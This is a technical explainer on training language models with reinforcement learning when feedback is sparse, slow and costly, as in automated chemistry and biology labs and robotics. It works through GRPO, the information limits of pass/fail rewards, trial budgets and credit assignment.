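# Reinforcement learning for language models on tasks with sparse, slow feedback, such as laboratory experiments and robotics

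## What makes a task slow and sparse, and how are language models trained on one?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers now apply it to large language models, mostly on tasks that a program can check within seconds or minutes, such as maths problems with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Tasks in laboratory science and robotics can rarely be checked so easily. A result may take hours or days, and it may be a single number for thousands of decisions.

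A program can check a maths answer by comparing the model's final number with the stored solution, which takes less than a second according to *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026). Checking a recipe for a battery material requires making the material. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory that does this for lithium halides, a family of compounds that might serve as the solid electrolyte in a battery. The robots spend about 19 minutes per sample dispensing powders and 20 minutes mixing them. A heating cycle then takes 21 hours on average. Grinding the product and preparing it for X-ray diffraction, which identifies the crystal structures that have formed, takes another 37 minutes, so the measurement starts more than 22 hours after the robots begin.

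Faster computers would barely shorten this wait. In another robotic laboratory, the recipe in *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026) holds each sample at 1,100 °C for 12 hours, after about five hours of heating from room temperature at the stated rates.

### Policy, episode, reward and update

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and in reinforcement learning this rule for choosing the next action is called a policy. An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the final result. The reward is the number used to score the attempt. An episode for a maths problem is one written answer, while one for a laboratory task might include a literature search, some simulations, a recipe and the robots' work at the furnace, with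 one measurement at the end.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the basic update, the policy gradient, to a product of two quantities. The first is the direction to move the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make a given action more likely. The second is a score for how good the outcome was, so a positive score makes the action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely. The training procedure does this for every token in a batch of episodes, then collects new episodes from the updated model and repeats.

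That product doesn't require a formula for how the world turns actions into results. The term for the environment's response drops out of the textbook's derivation because the response does not depend on the model's weights. A reading from a diffractometer can therefore replace a program's score without changing the mathematics. In practice, the reading differs in how long it takes, what it costs and how reliable it is.

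A raw reward is a poor guide on its own, since a score of 1 means little on a task that the model nearly always solves. Training methods therefore work with the advantage, the amount by which an attempt did better than expected. An older method, PPO, trains a second large model to supply the expectation. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed something cheaper: let the model attempt the same task several times, and take the group's average reward as the expectation. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, computes the advantage of attempt i as

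A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward of attempt i, G is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Every token in attempt i gets the same advantage. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy.

Suppose a model writes eight recipes for one target compound, and two of them yield it. Successes score 1 and failures 0. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each successful recipe gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two successful episodes and lowers, less strongly, the probability of every token in the six failures. If only one recipe succeeded, it would get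 +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each. If all eight failed, every reward would equal the mean, so the group would contribute nothing to the update.

Groups with no successful attempts are likely in discovery work. Of the first 75 samples that Fei and colleagues' AI agents proposed, only one had both good conductivity and the desired crystal structure in high purity. If a policy succeeded at that rate and its attempts were independent, about 90 percent of groups of eight would contain no success. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) also warns that when agents run a business in a test environment and successes are rare, a small group may contain none, in which case a yes-or-no reward leaves no contrast to learn from.

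On maths and code, developers can generate attempts in bulk. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, with GRPO for 10,400 steps. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts in total. A program matched final answers against known solutions and ran code against test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The lithium halide laboratory has two furnaces that hold six samples each, and samples can share a furnace only if they need the same heating profile. With both furnaces full, it would need 43 heating cycles, or more than five weeks, to process the 512 samples for one such step.

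### Sparse, delayed, expensive, noisy

Researchers often group the difficulties of such tasks together. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, says that feedback from an environment is usually "sparse and delayed", and tests its remedy on control environments and tool-using reasoning benchmarks. But sparsity, delay, cost and noise are separate properties, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

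A reward is sparse when the model gets a score only once or rarely in an episode. Rewards in RLVR are already sparse. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and later 65,536, before a program scored the result. Sparse rewards make it hard to tell which steps mattered. They also make updates erratic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that rewards that are mostly 0 or 1 vary more from sample to sample than rewards that cluster closely.

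Feedback delay is the time between the model's last action and the arrival of the reward. Rozanov and colleagues distinguish it from an older sense of "delayed reward" in reinforcement learning, which is the number of steps between an action and its reward, however long those steps take. The two can vary independently. In the business task of *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, a decision may take many days to show results, but these are simulated days that a computer can replay. The lithium halide work has the reverse pattern. Two of its three agents choose only a composition, a simple rule sets the furnace temperature, and the reward then takes most of a day to arrive. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, a set of conference slides, Rishabh Agarwal (2026) of Periodic Labs, a company that builds automated laboratories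 for training AI models, calls both simulations and physical laboratories "high-latency" sources of reward compared with a neural network that scores text.

Expense is the money, equipment or computing needed to produce each score. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes an expensive task outside the laboratory, in which a model proposes ways to improve another language model. Properly testing each proposal requires training that other model. Reinforcement learning samples many proposals, so the developers judged this too expensive and rewarded most of them on a predicted result instead. Spending more can reduce some delays. A second furnace doubles the number of samples per day, but adding furnaces doesn't shorten a 21-hour heating cycle.

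Noise means that the same action can earn different rewards, because a powder mixes unevenly, a gripper slips or a batch of cells grows badly. GRPO handles noise poorly in one respect, because dividing by the standard deviation removes all information about how large the differences were. For example, eight samples from equally good recipes might have measured purities of 48, 49, 49, 50, 50, 51, 51 and 52 percent. The mean is 50 and the standard deviation about 1.22, so the best reading gets an advantage of +1.63. That is nearly as large as the advantage a real success got in the earlier example, but here it reinforces measurement error. Other researchers have proposed leaving out the division because it also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that leaving it out weakens the signal from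 hard problems that only one or two attempts solve.

The table below compares common tasks. The waiting times for maths, code, model training and chemistry come from Rozanov and colleagues. Those for robots, cells and patients are rough orders of magnitude based on common practice. The entries on sparsity, cost and noise are judgements about typical cases.

| Task | Typical feedback delay | Sparse? | Expensive? | Noisy? |
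|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answer | Under 1 second | Yes: one score per answer | No | Hardly |
| Code with unit tests | Under 1 second for short programs; 2–30 minutes to compile and time code for a graphics chip | Yes, though separate tests can give partial scores | Little | Little, except where speed is the score |
| Model-training run | 2 minutes to 1 hour for small projects; under a day to several months for language models | Partly: interim measurements exist | Yes, in computing | Some: random starting conditions matter |
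| Chemical synthesis | About 1 hour to several weeks | Usually: one measurement at the end | Yes | Often |
| Robot task | Seconds to minutes, plus time to reset the scene | Usually: success or failure at the end | Yes, in hardware and supervision | Yes |
| Cell assay | Days to weeks | Usually: one reading per sample | Yes | Yes: cells differ between batches |
| Clinical outcome | Months to years | Yes | Extremely | Very: patients differ |

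Delay is a minor problem in robot tasks, unlike the other tasks here, because it is clear within a minute whether a robot arm has picked up a cup. But each attempt occupies a real machine, and a person or another machine has to put the cup back. GRPO is also harder to use with robots because it compares several attempts from the same starting point. A language model can easily answer one question sixteen times, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this is much less natural for a robot, which would have to return to an identical situation before each attempt. A simulator can restore the situation exactly. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, four continuations share the same history and the same future random events, so chance events cannot favour one of them.

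### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

End-to-end training updates the model on the final result of the whole task, without scoring its parts separately. For a materials task, one measured property would adjust the probability of every choice that led to it, from the first search query to the furnace temperature. Periodic Labs says it plans to train models in roughly this way. According to Maini (2026), in *Periodic Labs*, the company wants models that read the literature, run simulations and have promising materials made in its own laboratory. The measured outcome would then update the model, in place of the human preferences used to train ChatGPT. The company also plans to continue the model's basic training on text and data from its experiments, which changes the weights through next-token prediction, without a reward.

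A model can also use experimental results without any change to its weights. With in-context learning, the results go into the prompt, and the model uses them to produce its next output. Rozanov and colleagues list both adding feedback to the prompt and updating the weights as ways of using it.

The lithium halide campaign gave its agents feedback through their prompts. All three agents use OpenAI's GPT-5. After each round, the researchers' software adds the new measurements to a dataset, groups them by composition and passes them to the agents as text. One agent looks for odd results and proposes an experiment to explain them, while another looks for trends and extends them to untried combinations of metals. The number of samples that met both targets rose from one in the first 75 proposals (1.33 percent) to four in the last 75 (5.33 percent), but such small counts are weak evidence of learning.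 After the 289th sample, the team also added a statistical model that suggested 40 candidate compositions for the trend-seeking agent to choose from, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to GPT-5's reading of past results.

A result in a prompt can help immediately, and a single informative failure may be enough to redirect the next experiment. But the result stops helping once it leaves the prompt, and a growing record becomes harder to use, which is partly why Fei and colleagues added the statistical model. A weight update carries over to later tasks even when the prompt doesn't include the old results, but it requires many scored attempts, which are scarce in a laboratory. A successful campaign with a fixed model is evidence that language models can reason about experimental data, though it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning on such data would work.

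### Lambert's three directions, June 2025

The phrase "sparser domains" and much of the present debate go back to Lambert's essay *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects, in June 2025. RLVR had clearly worked on maths and code, and people were predicting that more of the same would improve models much further. Lambert thought this prediction treated three projects with very different prospects as one.

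The most predictable direction was to keep scaling RLVR, with more data and subject areas but no major new algorithms. He expected this to continue and to bring more frequent model releases. Pushing reinforcement learning into sparser domains was much less certain. By this he meant end-to-end training on tasks that take hours or days to return feedback, typically in science or robotics. He expected AI companies to turn to these tasks as gains on existing ones ran out. He thought continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights from its use in the world, depended on a scientific breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict.

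According to Lambert, training at the time generated 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer on maths and code problems, while the tasks people had in mind for the next stage, in sparser domains, would take 1 million to 100 million. Each attempt would include many prompts, model calls and exchanges with an environment, and the policy would learn from the end result. One reward would have to cover 100 times as much text at the low ends of the two ranges, and 1,000 times as much at the high ends.

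His definition combines two of the properties separated above. Token counts measure how thinly a reward is spread over an episode, hours and days measure its delay, and a task can be high in one and low in the other. Rewriting a large body of software to run faster might take millions of tokens and then minutes to test, while a synthesis recipe might take a few thousand tokens and then a day in the furnace. Success on the software task would be some evidence that training works on very long episodes, but almost none that it works when results arrive a day late.

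Lambert was "slightly on the side of pessimism" about whether end-to-end training would work in these domains. He expected the research to become more like complex robotics, where end-to-end reinforcement learning was not the leading method, and he thought major discoveries and better infrastructure would be needed before it worked. He also suspected that the long-running agents of the day got their abilities from training on shorter component tasks. In his optimistic case, algorithms would become able to learn from a single score spread across millions of tokens, and training would stay stable on episodes from outdated versions of the model. He was unsure whether longer and sparser tasks would teach a model anything different in kind. His essay predates the founding teams' first public results in this area, but in 2026 Agarwal, whose company had committed to the idea, still listed reinforcement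 learning for scientific discovery under "What's next?"

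## How much does one result teach, and how many results can training afford?

In Lambert's optimistic case, algorithms learn from a single score spread across millions of tokens. Information theory, the mathematics of how much a message can convey, sets a low limit on what such a score can contribute to training, although researchers disagree about how much that matters. Laboratory tasks also limit the number of scores, because each one requires a physical trial that takes time and money.

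### The most that a pass or fail can convey

The unit of information is the bit, the amount that someone gains by learning the result of a fair coin toss. An outcome with probability q conveys −log2 q bits, so surprising outcomes convey more than expected ones. If a policy succeeds at a task with probability p, a success conveys −log2 p bits and a failure conveys −log2(1 − p) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the entropy of the reward, which is the average information in one pass/fail score:

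H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 each term equals 0.5, and the total is 1 bit, the maximum. At p = 0.01 a success conveys 6.64 bits, but only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, which adds 0.066 bits to the average. The ninety-nine expected failures add 0.014. The total is about 0.08 bits, so about twelve such attempts convey as much as one attempt at p = 0.5. The formula is symmetrical, so a policy that succeeds 99 percent of the time also gets only 0.08 bits from each attempt.

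GRPO learns even less from hard tasks, because a group of attempts with no successes doesn't change the weights. At p = 0.01, about 92 percent of groups of eight (0.99^8) have no successes. On average, it would take about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to get one that changes the weights.

| Success rate p | Average information in a pass/fail score | Information in being shown the right answer | Groups of eight with no success |
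|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.81 bits | 2 bits | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits | 43% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 bits | 10 bits | 99% |

The third column is for supervised learning, where training shows the model a correct answer that it would have produced with probability p. As p approaches zero, the correct answer conveys more information and a pass/fail score conveys less. At a success rate of one in a hundred, the answer conveys about 80 times as much information as the score. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has used this kind of comparison to argue that a model must first reach a reasonable success rate through other training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that otherwise disputes the pessimistic reading, accepts this point. A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic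 Gap Between SL and RL*, reports 60 small training runs on the simplest possible case, memorising a random number between 1 and N. In theory, the number of episodes needed should stay fixed for supervised learning but grow with N when the model is told only "right" or "wrong". The runs matched this prediction, though a random number is the least favourable case for reinforcement learning, since nothing the model already knows can help it guess.

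John Schulman's proof sketch in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) shows that a policy-gradient update conveys at most H(advantage) bits about the reward, where H is entropy, however large the model and however long the episode. The update's direction depends on what the policy wrote before anyone scored it, so only the advantage contains new information about what the task rewards. If the policy never succeeds, the advantage has zero entropy and the update conveys nothing about the reward.

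### Less than one bit per million tokens

The philosopher Toby Ord uses this ceiling to argue that reinforcement learning uses computing power inefficiently, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so it gets information from every token. Ord puts this at no more than 16 bits per token at the start, when the model has no idea which token comes next, and about 3 bits for most of training. In reinforcement learning with a final pass/fail score, the model gets at most one bit per episode. For reasoning episodes of more than 10,000 tokens, that is under 0.0001 bits per token.

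Agents learn even less per token from long tasks. Ord's example is HCAST, a set of software and research tasks from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR let OpenAI's o3 read and write a total of about 16 million tokens per task, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that it wrote about a million of those tokens. Training on such tasks would yield less than one bit per million tokens generated, or roughly a millionth of what pre-training offers for the same computation. He also cites the programmer Steve Newman, who points out that learning one bit from each month-long project is a slow way to make progress.

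Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less than the limit in either kind of training. Developers could also get more information from each result by scoring partial success. And some bits are more useful than others, since much internet text is of little use.

Ord's comparison also means something different in a laboratory, where computing is often not the scarcest input. A short synthesis recipe could easily convey a hundred times more information per token than a million-token software project, but each test would still occupy a furnace. The useful measure there is bits per trial or bits per dollar. Ord's factor of a million doesn't affect that measure, but the entropy ceiling still applies.

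### Why a few bits may be enough

Reinforcement learning works well on language models even though a pass/fail score conveys at most one bit. Developers often see a model go from barely managing a task to nearly perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes see clear gains after ten. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* explains this by comparing what the bits are about. Pre-training supplies a great many bits, but they are about the wrong objective, because predicting one particular word in the middle of a solution has little to do with whether the solution works. A pass/fail score measures exactly what the developers want, so the essay argues that its signal, though small, is larger than the noise.

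According to the essay, training on a model's own successful attempts by next-token prediction works less well than the policy gradient, even though it yields information at every token. This supports the account above, because next-token prediction should do much better if the number of bits were all that mattered. However, the essay gives no measurements for this comparison and describes itself as speculative.

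Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They calculate the useful information from k attempts at one problem as k × H(R) bits, where H(R) is the entropy of the reward R. They expected this signal to be small but clean, because over many attempts the features of an answer that lead to success keep appearing with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. In supervised training, nothing marks which features of an example matter, so the model has to store all of them.

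If so, reinforcement learning should work with very few trainable parameters. To test this, the researchers froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, and trained only a small add-on that recombines directions already present in the model's weight matrices. The add-on had as few as 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. They trained it on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school maths problems. With 13 parameters, GRPO raised accuracy from 76 to 91 percent, while supervised training reached 83 percent. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95 percent and supervised training 84 percent.

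*LoRA Without Regret* supports the same conclusion with a larger add-on. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, also leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of extra ones. On maths problems, reinforcement learning worked as well with the smallest LoRA as it did when training the whole model. Schulman had expected this from an estimate of how much information the training provides. One of the runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. At no more than one bit per attempt, that is at most 320,000 bits, and the smallest LoRA had 3 million parameters to store them. By the same count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason from at most 5.3 million bits.

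The choice of model complicates both results. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main maths experiments because Qwen's pre-training is known to have included data that improves maths performance, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. Morris and colleagues used Qwen for their headline result, and found that it needed fewer trained numbers than Llama at every scale. In their second set of experiments, on harder problems, the same Qwen model scored 88 percent on GSM8K before reinforcement learning, rather than 76, so some of the 15-point gain may come from the test format. The gains on harder tests are more persuasive. Training 13 numbers raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, while training every weight with GRPO raised it to 55.2 percent.

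A 26-byte change more plausibly adjusts abilities the model already had than adds a new body of knowledge. The essay also concedes that reinforcement learning can make small, very precise changes to a strong model but can't teach it a language from scratch. This is why developers now put so much effort into "mid-training", an extra stage of next-token training on examples that resemble the target task. For laboratory work, this implies that a model should propose workable experiments fairly often before anyone pays for trials.

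A small change to the weights can still take many trials to find. Morris and colleagues went through the 7,500 GSM8K problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so finding their 26-byte change took 90,000 scored answers. A small change may even be harder to find directly than a large one. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) report that training very few parameters often gives worse results because the reward is so sparse. They first train a model without that restriction, then train a small add-on to imitate it token by token.

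### Measurements carry more than one bit

Laboratory instruments usually return more than a pass or a fail. A reward with B distinguishable values can carry up to log2 B bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a pass or a fail. A computer can store a reading in 32 bits, but as Ord points out, a model could probably use only a few of them, and much of the rest is noise.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs an automated laboratory. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a fluorescent protein outside living cells, and the laboratory tested four copies of each mixture. At first, the standard deviation among copies was often more than 40 percent of their mean. After staff changed some of the stock solutions, the typical figure fell to 17 percent.

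With that much noise, two mixtures must differ in yield by a factor of about 1.4 before single readings can reliably separate them. Yields in the plates ran from about 0.06 grams per litre for a typical poor group of mixtures to 0.78 for one of the best. Steps of 1.4 divide that range into about eight levels, or 3 bits. Averaging four copies halves the error and gives about fifteen levels, or nearly 4 bits. So a graded reading could convey three times as much information as the best possible pass/fail score, while the three extra copies add only about one more bit. A graded score also helps with the all-failure groups. Eight mixtures that all miss the target will still have different yields, so GRPO can compare them, although it will reward some differences that are due to noise.

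Policy-gradient training would still leave most of an instrument's data unused. In the quantum-dot experiment in *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a plate reader measured absorption at three wavelengths and light emission at 24, repeatedly over eight hours, for each of 96 samples. A policy-gradient update would reduce each sample's record to one number. Schulman notes that the limit of a few bits per episode may apply only to policy gradients. Methods that train a model to predict what it will observe could learn more from the same experiment.

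### A budget of 51,200 trials

A modest training run might use 64 tasks with 8 attempts each per update, or 512 trials, the same number R1-Zero used per step. One hundred updates would take 51,200 trials, and pass/fail scores would convey at most 51,200 bits. At a success rate of 1 percent, they would convey about 4,100 bits. Only around 490 of the 6,400 groups of 8 attempts would contain a success, and the other 5,900 would have no effect on the model.

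If each result takes three days and the policy has to learn from one batch before it proposes the next, 100 updates would take 300 days, even if all 512 trials in each batch run at the same time. The essay reports clear gains after as few as ten updates, which would take a month. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take 85 years.

Ginkgo's published prices show roughly what a trial costs. Ginkgo Cloud Lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents* lists a $39-per-sample test of whether a given protein can be made in the lab's cell-free system, with results in up to 10 days. According to its catalogue, the lab will also make and purify a minibinder, a small protein designed to attach to a target, and measure the yield, for $149 per sample in 7 to 11 days.

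| | Protein expression test | Minibinder production and yield |
|---|---|---|
| Price per sample | $39 | $149 |
| One update (512 trials) | $20,000 | $76,000 |
| 100 updates (51,200 trials) | $2.0 million | $7.6 million |
| 100 updates in turn | up to 1,000 days | 700 to 1,100 days |

A large AI company could afford either total even at these list prices, and would presumably pay less when ordering 51,200 samples. The wait would be harder to accept, because such a run would take two or three years, and developers now release several generations of models in that time.

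The cost of information depends heavily on the success rate. At a success rate of 50 percent, the $39 test costs $39 per bit. At 1 percent, it costs about $480 per bit, and each success costs $3,900. Anything that raises the success rate before the trials begin, such as mid-training or a cheap simulation that filters out bad proposals, could therefore pay for itself quickly.

Ginkgo charges by the sample, so any figure for the cost of robot time is an assumption. If a robot attempt takes five minutes, including putting the objects back, 51,200 attempts take about 4,270 robot-hours. Each $10 in the hourly cost of the robot and its supervision adds about $43,000 to the total. Working around the clock, one robot would need 178 days and ten would need 18. Robot tasks fit the budget much better than chemistry does, because their results arrive immediately and nearly all the time is spent on attempts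 that can run in parallel.

### What automated laboratories produce

Turnaround times on a price list include queues and shipping, so the output of working laboratories is a better guide to what the equipment can do.

Bai and colleagues' system uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to plan experiments, build a simulated copy of the laboratory and write the programs that run its equipment. In its main physical test, the system made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. A pipetting robot carried out 236 commands to fill a plate of 96 wells. A robotic arm then moved the plate through 19 stages of transfer, sealing and loading, and the plate reader held it at 60 °C for 8 hours while taking measurements. The experiment compared 48 combinations of acidity and ingredients, which leaves two wells for each. With one trial per well, 512 trials would need six plates, and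 one reader would take two days to process them.

Radical AI, a materials company in New York, can make and characterise more than 25 alloys a day, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). That is high for metals, but at 25 a day one update would take almost three weeks. The laboratory makes all its samples and takes its X-ray and microscope measurements automatically. The tensile test, which pulls a sample until it breaks, is only semi-autonomous, so a training run that rewarded strength would still need people for each measurement.

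The OpenAI and Ginkgo project is the largest of these. In six months it used more than 580 plates to test 36,000 mixtures and produced almost 150,000 data points. Smith and colleagues conclude that this is enough data for reinforcement learning. They have a good case on the number of trials, since 36,000 mixtures is about 70 percent of the budget above.

| Laboratory | Output | One update (512 trials) | 100 updates |
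|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Ginkgo, cell-free protein | 36,000 mixtures in six months | 2.6 days | 8.5 months |
| Bai and colleagues, quantum dots | 96 wells per 8 hours, one reader | 2 days | 6.5 months |
| Radical AI, alloys | 25 a day (company figure) | 20 days | 5.6 years |
| Fei and colleagues, lithium halides | 12 samples per 21-hour cycle | 38 days | 10 years |

The table assumes that each laboratory works continuously at the stated rate and starts a new batch as soon as the last one ends. The OpenAI and Ginkgo project had gaps between its six rounds, each of 32 to 146 plates. The reaction normally takes 20 hours, but the last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each. Between rounds, staff bought ingredients that GPT-5 had requested, prepared better cell extract and changed what data the model received. At 20 days per round, 100 updates would take five and a half years.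 The project shows that an automated laboratory can supply enough trials for a training run, but it completed far fewer rounds than a run needs.

### Breakdowns, silent failures and human repair

Automated laboratories also stop when something goes wrong. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix, heat and analyse powders through the night. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty ingredient container can halt the whole sequence. The system then alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Sisson reports that the A-Lab still works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher.

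People also still do much of the routine work. Ginkgo's staff prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents, and wrote all the protocols that ran the instruments. In the quantum-dot experiment, researchers mixed the stock solutions by hand and pipetted them into the first plate. GPT-6 Astra could work out a new robot movement by repeatedly reasoning, writing code, acting and looking at the result, but these cycles were too slow for the chemistry. The system therefore saved each successful movement as an ordinary program that runs without the model, and called the model again only when something unexpected happened.

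Silent failures are worse for training than halts, which delay work but are noticed. Bai and colleagues found that some devices failed without returning an error, so the agent could not tell success from failure. In reinforcement learning, a good recipe ruined by a blocked pipette would get a low score, and the update would make the model less likely to propose that recipe.

When successes are rare, recording a failure as a success can do more harm than the reverse. If 1 percent of recipes work and the laboratory wrongly passes 1 percent of the rest, about half of all recorded successes are false. The A-Lab's history suggests this is a realistic concern. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. The journal later published a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported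 the claims. A training run would have updated the model on those results the same day, before outside experts could review them, which can take months.

The conditions of a trial can also change with the laboratory's workload. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20, and others went into a different machine that shook them for 6 hours. The same mixture could therefore get a different score. In the third of their later rounds of improvements, Smith and colleagues began giving GPT-5 the actual incubation times, along with reagent batch numbers and records of liquid-handling errors, none of which a reward alone would contain.

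GPT-5's own mistakes were rare by comparison, with fundamental flaws in only two of its 480 plate designs. In one, a bug in converting nanolitres to microlitres left every well with nothing but two sugars. A validation program checked each design before the laboratory ran it, and the team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed the check.

### What parallel equipment can and can't speed up

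The time for a training run is roughly

T = U × (d + N/r)

where U is the number of updates, d is the time one trial takes from start to result, N is the number of trials per update and r is the rate at which the laboratory can process them. More equipment raises r and shrinks the second term. It has no effect on U × d, which is the 300 days in the example above.

Raising r means enlarging every stage, because the slowest one sets the rate. Fei and colleagues' laboratory would need 86 furnaces instead of 2 to heat 512 samples at once. Even then, at its present speeds, a single dispensing station would take almost a week to dispense the powders, and a single grinding station would take 13 days to grind the products. Plates of small wells avoid much of this because one machine can fill hundreds of wells in a single run, which is a large part of why the biology project tested so many more samples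 than the two materials laboratories.

Labour and overheads per trial also fall as a laboratory grows, because the same building and staff serve more experiments, but every trial still uses up materials. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* says that the cost of reagents becomes the limiting factor at the scale of automated laboratories. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, goes further in *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He claims that automation turns research spending from 95 percent overhead into 90 percent reagents and yields ten times as much data per dollar. OpenAI and Ginkgo both have an interest in promoting this view.

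The ingredients for these reactions are cheap. The best earlier recipe cost $1,676 per litre, and each well holds 20 microlitres, so the ingredients for one well cost about 3 cents. Testing 51,200 mixtures four times each would use about $6,900 of ingredients, compared with $2 million at the $39 list price. The comparison is loose, because Ginkgo's customers each send a different protein, which needs its own DNA, while the project with OpenAI made only one protein. The $6,900 also leaves out plates, pipette tips, machines and staff. But a company that owned its laboratory and chose a suitable assay could probably run the trials for much less than the list price.

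The number of rounds is therefore the hardest limit to overcome by spending more money. A developer can use fewer, larger updates. If the laboratory has room, 10 updates of 5,120 trials use the same total and take 30 days instead of 300. Each update is then less noisy because it averages over more trials, but the policy can change what it tries only ten times. The developer could also keep training on older episodes while waiting for results, or replace some trials with simulations. Otherwise, the developer can choose experiments with a shorter d. One hundred updates take just over a month with an 8-hour reaction, if six plate readers run in parallel, but almost six years with a three-week cell culture.

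## How can one final score tell a model which steps were right?

A policy that gets enough results still has to learn which of its actions caused them, and so which to change. This problem is called credit assignment. GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage. If an agent chooses good ingredients and then overheats them, the experiment fails, and the update makes both choices less likely. If the agent makes a mistake and succeeds anyway, the update reinforces the mistake.

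*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 recent papers on credit assignment for language models. The problem gets harder as models move from answering questions to acting. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 131,000 tokens per task over 64 turns, where a turn is one model response followed by a reply from its tools or surroundings.

### How many episodes does one choice need?

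A toy case shows how the difficulty grows with length. An episode consists of T choices, each either right (+1) or wrong (−1). The policy starts by choosing at random, and the reward is the sum of the choices, R = a_1 + a_2 + … + a_T. To find the effect of the first choice, the training procedure can multiply each episode's reward by a_1 and average over many episodes, which is essentially what a policy gradient does. Since a_1 × a_1 is always 1,

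R × a_1 = 1 + a_1 × (a_2 + … + a_T)

The 1 is the effect of the first choice, and the other term comes from the remaining T − 1 choices. That term averages zero but has variance T − 1, so averaging over N episodes leaves noise of about √((T − 1)/N). It takes about T − 1 episodes for the noise to shrink to the size of the first choice's effect.

With 500 choices, that takes 499 episodes, and halving the noise again takes about 2,000. If the environment scored each choice separately, one episode would be enough. The same episodes provide evidence about all 500 choices at once, so an update based on the 512 trials budgeted earlier would adjust about 84 percent of the choices in the right direction. If the reward were only a pass or fail based on whether most choices were right, reaching the same accuracy would take about 57 percent more episodes.

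The number of choices that affect the result matters more than the number of tokens. If only 10 of the 500 choices affect the reward, the noise on each of those 10 falls to the size of the signal after about nine episodes. Zhang similarly argues that a shared advantage works tolerably well for maths because an answer contains few critical decisions relative to its length. The survey at one point gives a signal-to-noise ratio per action that is roughly 100 times worse for an agent with 100 turns, but it later includes the caveat that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general.

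### When nearly every attempt fails

The toy case rewards partial success, but many real tasks don't. Suppose a task has 500 steps, a policy gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The policy then succeeds with probability 0.99^500, or about one in 152. A batch of 512 attempts would contain three or four successes on average.

A typical failed attempt at this task has five wrong steps and 495 right ones. If at least one other attempt in the group succeeded, GRPO lowers the probability of all 500 steps. Making a single step perfect would raise the policy's success rate only from 0.657 to 0.664 percent, which is almost impossible to see. But if every step became 99.9 percent reliable, the success rate would rise to 61 percent.

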